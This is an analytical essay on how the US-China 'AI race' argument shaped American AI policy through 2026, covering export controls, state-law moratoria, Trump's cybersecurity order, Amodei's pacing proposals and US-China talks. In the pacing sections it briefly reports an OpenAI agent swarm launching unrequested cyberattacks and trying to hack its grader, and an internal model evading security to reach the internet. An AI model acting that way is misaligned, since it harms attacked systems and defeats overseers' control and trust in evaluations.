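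The way Chinese companies publish their models is better evidence of whether China is racing. A government that believed AGI would bring lasting dominance would have good reason to keep its country's best models secret, but Chinese companies let anyone download theirs, including Americans. They may be doing this to win customers while they are behind, and could stop once they are ahead.

China does compete with the United States in military AI. He and Heeks quote Chinese military lawmakers and experts who call AI "a focal point in major power competition", and note that the People's Liberation Army is preparing for "intelligentized warfare". An army doesn't need AGI to guide drones or choose targets with AI, so these plans support the military case for export controls more than the claim that China is racing to AGI.

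The published evidence is consistent with China competing hard in AI without having committed itself to reaching AGI first. China could still have a secret AGI program, as the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program. Satellites would probably spot the data centers it needed, but could not easily show what kind of model the data centers were training.

### Whether China would slow down if others did

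How China would respond to a US slowdown is the question with the least evidence, because the United States has never tried one. China might accept a limit on frontier training more easily if it mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, since it could do that with existing models. But it might see such a limit as a way to keep it permanently behind. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard joins a pause only when the possible catastrophe is much worse than one that would persuade the leader.

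Chinese commentators expressed this suspicion when American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thought fast-improving Chinese models had made American companies nervous: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Qi notes that Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation along with the slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to develop AI openly, but did not say whether China would slow down.

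Amodei's two requests may work against each other. Chip controls slow China whether or not it agrees, so they protect a cautious American company from being overtaken. But they also make the slowdown look like a way to hold China back, which could make an agreement harder to reach. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but that would give up part of the protection Anthropic wants. The two governments were discussing AI in 2026, and any proposals for such a trade would reveal more about China's intentions than its public statements do.

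### Whether American policy changed Chinese policy

In 2014, China's government set out to create a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030. The United States did not begin tightening its chip export controls until 2018, and it issued its October 2022 rules four years after that. The controls therefore cannot have caused the policy, though they may have made it more urgent.

The export controls also gave Chinese companies a practical reason to buy from domestic suppliers. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. But a chipmaker can gain from losing an American competitor while an AI laboratory that has to use its chips falls further behind. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts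 expected tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing power, but also thought that demand for affordable AI could speed up the move to domestic chips.

After Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to resume in 2025, the Chinese government raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025, Chinese regulators also announced that Nvidia had violated the country's antitrust law. This suggests that China did not want its own chips only because it could not buy American ones. That is a problem for Sacks's argument, because a government that is determined to be independent will not let its companies become dependent for long. But Beijing may have become so determined because Washington had cut off supplies before, in which case the earlier controls were partly responsible. It may also have raised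 objections to bargain for better chips.

Researchers could compare chips that the United States restricts with older kinds that it does not. If Chinese subsidies and private investment had been rising at similar rates for both before October 2022, and then rose faster for the restricted chips, that would be good evidence that the controls affected investment. Researchers could repeat the test using the dates of later American rules.

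The effect of race talk alone would be harder to detect, since American officials have usually talked about a race while restricting chips. The best period to examine is the year after August 2025, when Washington allowed more chip sales but kept saying that it had to win. If Chinese plans for AGI became more ambitious in that period, the talk would be a likelier cause than the controls. The cautious wording on AGI in China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 gives no sign of such an effect. But a five-year plan takes a long time to write, and Chinese leaders might not publish their reaction. To show that race talk had made them race, a historian would need drafts and internal discussions in which officials cited American statements as a reason to spend more on AGI.

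## The race argument against US rules on AI, 2018 to May 2026

To help the US win the race, export controls restrict what American companies can sell. More often, though, American companies and officials have used the race claim to argue against regulating those companies. They add the premise that rules at home would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on, putting China ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls this trade of oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice".

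### Facebook and California

Mark Zuckerberg made the race argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Transformer quotes his warning that if Americans restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His prepared notes, which Abiri quotes, included a response to calls to break up Facebook, saying that this would "strengthen" Chinese companies. Congress passed no general privacy law afterward, but it had also failed to pass one for years before, so the argument about China may have made little difference.

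In 2024, opponents used the race argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

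The campaign got the result it wanted, but mostly for reasons other than the one on its website. Newsom's main objection was to the bill's design, which singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also worried about holding back innovation, but he had reason to worry about that even without a foreign rival, because California is home to most of the leading AI companies.

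### OpenAI's advice to the White House

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same." R1 came out too late to have caused the decision, so Sacks was using it as a justification after the fact.

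Three days later Trump ordered a plan to sustain America's "global AI dominance", and the White House asked for suggestions. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, at least one for every policy OpenAI proposed. OpenAI used competition with China to argue for building data centers faster, using more AI in government and loosening copyright limits on training data. It made the same argument for exempting companies from state laws, which it said could weaken both the economy and national security. In return, companies would voluntarily cooperate with the federal government.

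Other developers sent similar advice. Google asked for a federal override of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful system at short notice.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state rules, much as OpenAI had asked. This is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence, because Trump had announced the goal of AI dominance and revoked Biden's rules before the company made its request. OpenAI was giving the White House reasons for something it already meant to do.

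### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on the argument that the US was in a race with China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down."

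The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Senators still believed in the race. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who helped lead the opposition, had said at a hearing in May that "we want to win against China". Opponents disputed that this goal justified the moratorium, which would have blocked state laws protecting children and artists without replacing them with federal rules. It would also have blocked state rules on how landlords or employers use automated decisions, and it is hard to see how those rules could help China build a better model.

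In December 2025 Trump tried to do part of the same thing alone. He signed an executive order aimed at state rules that his administration considered too burdensome, again in the name of national and economic security. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relied on threats, which the White House applied unevenly. OpenAI had earlier described state laws as a danger to national security, but according to Semafor, by May 2026 it was promoting AI regulation in the states with the administration's permission.

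### The draft order of May 2026

The race argument came closest to determining a US policy decision on May 21, 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. Some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington.

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company had refused to release it to the public. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* that some officials wanted the government to vet every new model, while others wanted to require reviews only from companies seeking federal contracts. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the system he wanted to the approval of new drugs.

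The draft was much milder than that. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the leaked text. Most of it concerned the government's own computers and a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies could share news of software flaws. The part about frontier AI worked as follows:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models counted as "covered frontier models".
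- A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government would pick those partners together, so that operators of banks, hospitals and utilities could find and fix weaknesses early.
- Nothing in these provisions authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

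The draft counted the 90 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which came before its public release. A developer that took part could therefore have waited longer than 90 days before selling the model to everyone. News reports often described the 90 days as a wait before public release.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a voluntary review, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). They had reasons besides safety. Leading developers were already letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, so the order would have added little. The White House had also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI's nearly as capable GPT-5.5 did not face the same scrutiny. Anthropic might well have preferred a written procedure for that reason.

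Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked Trump that week for something tougher, with mandatory testing. Industry officials had pushed for looser terms, with a window of 14 days instead of 90.

### The phone calls

Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised Trump. He joined a review of the draft that week, and officials left believing he would support it. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that he began objecting on Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling the staff. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He also feared that a voluntary process would one day become mandatory.

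Nobody seems to have denied Sacks's call, but accounts differ on who else changed Trump's mind. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, who run companies that build frontier models, had helped persuade him. Musk called this false and said "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* places all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which fits either version.

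Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He added that the order "could have been a blocker." Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* objects that the draft would not have blocked anything, because it did not require companies to submit anything. Sacks's worry that a voluntary process might become mandatory is a better argument than Trump's, but it concerns what a later government might do. Congress or a future president could impose mandatory reviews whether or not a voluntary program came first.

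Trump heard the race argument and repeated it within hours. Evidence this direct is unusual, because in most cases there is only a speech and, some time later, a decision. Still, people close to the events offered several other explanations for the delay. One told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to chief executives who could not come at short notice. Agencies had also been fighting over who would run the tests. If Trump already disliked regulation and the chief executives would be missing from the photograph, he would have needed little persuasion from an argument about China, although it gave him a respectable reason to offer reporters.

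### What Trump signed in June

Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed the order in private. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences from the May draft. The order cut the window for government access from 90 days to 30 and gave the commerce secretary a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won on timing but lost overall, because "practically the same document was signed anyway."

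Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who gave Sacks more credit, saying that he had secured a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, and had pushed for the ban on reading the order as a licensing scheme. But all three were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the negotiations, but they cannot be what changed between May 21 and June 2.

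The race with China was no less real in June than in May, so it can't explain why Trump signed. At most, it can explain a twelve-day delay and a window 60 days shorter. The industry had been asking for a shorter window anyway, so that change might have happened without the race.

There was little agreement about what the signed order did. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who feared that officials would use it to gain control over many other aspects of AI.

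Thierer's fear is hard to check, because the government did not publish the framework that the order called for. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a "de facto" licensing system. If that description is right, Sacks had a point about voluntary reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge which models meet it, and for giving no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

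The race argument for the moratorium failed almost completely in 2025, when it had to persuade a majority of senators, many of whom had state laws to defend. It worked in 2026 probably because it only had to persuade Trump, who was already inclined to agree. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) criticize the administration for having no reliable process for settling such disagreements, which left its policy dependent on whoever had talked to Trump last.

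### Harms that a country can reduce alone

Even if the race claim is true, it does not count equally against every rule. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) compares much of AI regulation to air pollution law. The Clean Air Act prevents harm to Americans whatever China does, so nobody says the United States should repeal it until China passes a similar law. Companies are already liable for fraud and libel under American law, and a new agency could extend similar protection to property and cybersecurity without waiting for China.

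Climate change is a harder case, since emissions anywhere warm the whole planet, but Sunstein argues that one country cutting its own emissions still helps. The same holds, within limits, for a worldwide AI disaster. If American and Chinese developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing one, the total risk would be 19 percent. If American rules removed the American risk and China did nothing, the total would fall to 10 percent. The rules would fail to lower the total only if they raised the Chinese risk to at least 19 percent, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. Whether that would happen depends on the particular rule, so China's failure to adopt the same rule doesn't show that it would be useless.

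The May draft was an easy case under this test. It was meant to let American banks and hospitals repair their software before hackers could use a model like Mythos against them. The repairs would also protect against a Chinese model with the same abilities, so a rival about to catch up is, if anything, a reason to start them sooner.

Sunstein says that rules should not stifle useful innovation or endanger American interests, and that a rule against AI-enabled hacking could backfire if it also held back the AI that defends against hacking. A reader, Matt Reardon, replied under the essay that the dispute is mostly about stricter rules, the kind that would make people feel safe from human extinction. Those rules would restrain the same work that might win everything for whoever finishes first, and nobody knows how large either effect is. Reardon's reply is fair, because Sunstein's distinction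 rebuts the race argument against liability, reporting and security rules but adds little to what the models of racing already showed about limits on frontier development.

### Whether looser rules buy a lead

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, but argues that deregulation would not deliver it. Abiri rejects all three claims that the case for deregulation depends on: that it would produce a lasting lead, that the rules seriously slow developers, and that the lead would be worth more to national security than the protection lost.

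Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, it is a poor reason to give up permanent safeguards. But a supporter of racing can use the same figures to argue that when the lead is only a few months, a delay of a few months could eliminate it. Which reading is right depends on whether a short lead has any lasting value.

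On the second point, much of the research concerns environmental rules. A review that Abiri cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. This is useful evidence against the idea that rules always cripple an industry. It is less relevant to a contest that a few months might decide, because car makers were not trying to be first to build something that would end the competition.

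Abiri's third point is that loosening rules makes the country less safe by spreading tools for hacking, disinformation and eventually biological weapons. The risk is real, but Abiri overstates it by writing that deregulation "guarantees" the release of AGI that people cannot control. In the formal models, racing makes disaster more likely, but how much more likely depends on the assumptions.

It is also wrong to describe China as a rival without rules. Since 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep their products in line with "core socialist values". Beijing did drop a general licensing requirement from the draft, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that its lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Like the United States,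 but to a lesser degree, China seems to be trading regulation for competitive advantage, while keeping the controls that matter most to the Communist Party. Each government can then point to the other's leniency, which is what Abiri means by "mutually assured deregulation".

### What rules cost

The best case against regulation rests on the practical burden to developers rather than on slogans about China. Testing takes staff and time, companies lose sales while a finished model waits, and a developer that sells one product nationwide may have to comply with the laws of 50 states. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, call a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part will release its model later than one that doesn't. They also mention that six models came out in a recent three-month period. If CAISI could test two models at once for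 90 days each, testing those six would take nine months.

Frazier and Rozenshtein do not quantify the harm from a delay, but a rough estimate is possible. If AI improves tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, it improves by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days and 1.2 in 30. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind, so a 90-day wait for every American model could have erased the American lead among models that people can use.

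But it would not have erased the lead in the laboratory, because the order delayed release and a developer could keep training its next model while the government examined the last one. Chinese developers could not learn from a model they had no access to. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train their own models on answers from Anthropic's models. If distillation is as important as American officials say, holding back a new model for a few weeks might slow China more than it slows the United States. The American company would still lose sales and so have a reason to object, but losing sales does not mean the country loses its lead.

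Companies that already submit models to CAISI could supply better figures than this, because they know how many days the testing added before release and how many employees it occupied. If it took a week and a dozen people, the burden would be trivial for a company that spends billions on data centers, though perhaps not for a start-up. If engineers had to stop work on the next model to help, the burden would be serious. Rules that require only a report should burden companies less than rules that require a wait, so the figure for one kind would be a poor guide to the other.

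Conflicting state laws would be a problem even without competition from China, and the solution is one national standard. When two states require different tests for the same danger, a company pays for both and nobody is safer. The moratorium would have ended the conflict by removing the states' rules without adding federal ones. Anyone mainly concerned about duplication should have asked Congress for a single set of tests, which could have been strict.

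## The call to slow frontier AI in September 2026 and the answers to it

AI companies used the race claim to oppose government rules, and two of them also made allowance for rivals in their own safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. The revision allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer, though its safeguards could still fall almost to the level of its least careful rival's.

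OpenAI reasoned that a release adds little danger if the public already faces the same danger from someone else's model. This makes sense for misuse, since a criminal who can already use one model to plan an attack gains little from another. It makes less sense for loss of control, because each poorly controlled model adds a separate chance of disaster.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it stopped promising to do so regardless of what its competitors did. The new version of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made any delay depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.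 In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he wrote that two developments had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

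The other development was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident shows that agents can pursue aims their developers did not give them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

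Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, so he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In the formal models of pacing, the value of a delay also depends on whether safety research can use the time.

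Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean halting training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Every frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, check that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
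- Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that evaluators could make a later agreement easier to keep, although they do not slow development by themselves.

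*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Agreeing committed the four men to little, since the steps that would limit their companies' speed required everyone else to take part.

### Washington's answer

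Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins." ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and suggested that winning would help the country deal with the risks. Winning might help against a hostile government armed with AI, but it would not help against the danger Amodei described, in which a developer loses control of its own system. The swarm that alarmed Amodei came from an American company, and the United States was already ahead.

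The leaders of the House of Representatives responded differently to the call. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with industry leaders, but did not want to lose the American edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat, wanted Congress to act immediately to slow development. Neither said what measures Congress should take.

David Sacks told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem,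 because the companies would not need a private agreement. Antitrust law also does not stop one company from slowing down by itself, so even if Sacks's challenge was unfair to the industry, it was fair to Anthropic as a single company.

### Whether slowing down would help China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that there are two ways to win the AI race and that Amodei's plan threatens both. One is to reach superintelligence first. The other is to create the open-weight model everyone else builds on, and Leavy thinks China is already winning that contest. People downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants inspectors, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

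The objection holds for frontier models but not for every open-weight model. Parekh notes that the legal framework Amodei proposed in November covers only companies at or near the frontier. Other American developers could therefore still give away less advanced models, and much of the competition for users in poorer countries is between models of that kind.

The objection about reaching superintelligence first is harder to answer. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month, so a six-month lead would last a year and a twelve-month lead two years. By then the slowdown would have delayed the most advanced models by six or twelve months, the same length as the original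 lead. The United States could not get the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted and remain ahead unless China slowed down too.

China might slow down because it agreed to, because it lacked chips, or because its developers had fewer new American models to learn from. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on export controls. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports his view that any slowdown by democracies should be small enough to preserve their companies' lead over China. Anthropic argues more broadly, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

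In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant. This is a problem for Amodei in particular, because he argues for slowing down on the grounds that developers could lose control.

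Chinese commentators saw the two American camps as more alike than the Americans did. In the state-run Global Times, Qi had already argued that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to hold China back, so they were not really in conflict. Chen quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that Washington's growing focus on containing China was pushing safety aside, and that governments should not use AI governance "to lock in existing technological advantages".

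Xin's description of Amodei's plan is accurate, even though a Chinese state-run newspaper would be expected to object to any rule that keeps China behind. The plan aims to preserve the American lead, so a Chinese official would have little reason to accept a slowdown on its terms unless they feared losing control of AI more than remaining second.

### Whether a leading company should set the pace

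Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules. Anthropic already does the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require, so the requirement would cost its rivals more.

Karpf is most critical of the evaluators. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors have power because the government requires them and can fine the bank. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Karpf also argues that evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, which advertises entry-level positions at around $400,000 a year, because they do the same work for a fifth of the money. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. He would rather have the Federal Trade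 Commission enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

This is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators. It is weaker against Amodei's November proposal, made two months after Karpf wrote, because by then he was asking for mandatory testing by people who could stop a company's work. Amodei also wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from liability, which brings him closer to Karpf.

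### The accord and the talks with China

Trump's first formal response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies that train frontier models should monitor the models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all.

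The accord creates no legal requirements and no limit on speed. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. This is close to what Karpf had warned against, although the accord leaves open turning its measures into law later.

The talks with China had begun shortly before. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for such alerts and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits.

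The White House announced that the U.S. and China would both call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese statement kept the word "AI". The next exchange was due "by" November in the American statement and "in" November in the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel between the two countries. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. The hotline helped them communicate in a crisis, but both kept building missiles, and the AI channel likewise leaves both countries free to race. Within a week of the summit, Trump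 rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He seems to have been willing to exchange warnings with China, but not to accept joint rules that might limit American companies.

### Whether the November dialogue met

On November 10, Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His plans included no commitment to slow development. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

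The presidents met on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence, without defining the word. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI.

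On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The presidents talked about AI in November, which the two governments may count as the exchange they had promised. It is unclear whether the officials who would compare testing methods also met. Xi's request for coordination is some evidence against the claim that China would refuse to cooperate on safety, but he did not offer to slow down, and asking for talks commits China to little.

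The table compares Amodei's September plan with what had happened by early December.

| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| **Evaluators inside companies** | Anthropic had begun working with them, and six companies had agreed to outside audits |
| **Limits agreed among democracies** | Six American companies had agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, but not to limit their speed |
| **Coordination with China** | The two governments had agreed to talk and to report incidents, but not to slow down |

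### Amodei's November essay

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh summarizes its five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** a developer assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed testers examine the models and can block a release or further training.
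- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a developer has to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** a developer may not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei suggested that the wait before using a new model in AI research should be 60 to 90 days at first, and that a government agency should be able to extend it. He wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, whereas the industry had earlier asked for federal law to override state laws.

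Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. These are mainly reasons a pause would be undesirable. Only the behavior of other states bears on whether it is feasible, and the talks with China had not yet tested that. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed that nobody could build AI safely, so he evidently thinks that at least his own company could stop.

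In the essay, Amodei repeats his case for being among the leaders, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a leading company that adopts good safety practices attracts recruits and customers, and that its rivals copy the practices to compete. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He concedes that staying ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can have some of this influence without being first.

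Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers that concession important because, if a company in second place can still improve the industry's practices, the wish to improve them is a weaker reason to race for first. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so he doubts that spreading them justifies the extra speed. But he supports keeping states free to regulate frontier AI, and agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

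Other critics want the companies to stop without waiting for anyone else. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström (2026) defends it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. The length of the delay would depend on how soon rivals took the company's place.

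### Whether anyone has slowed down

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of its internal models got around security measures and gained unauthorized access to the internet. In the November essay, Anthropic also announced a delay, moving the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

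Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's view that "a six-week delay is very substantial". At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner estimated, AI improves by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. The delay would also use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company. It would therefore be a real disadvantage if competitors continued at full speed, but six weeks is a short time to solve problems that Amodei thought might need another year or two.

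Anthropic also began an experiment with a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work. Häggström calculates that if it took six more generations of models to reach the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, the six waits would add 84 days.

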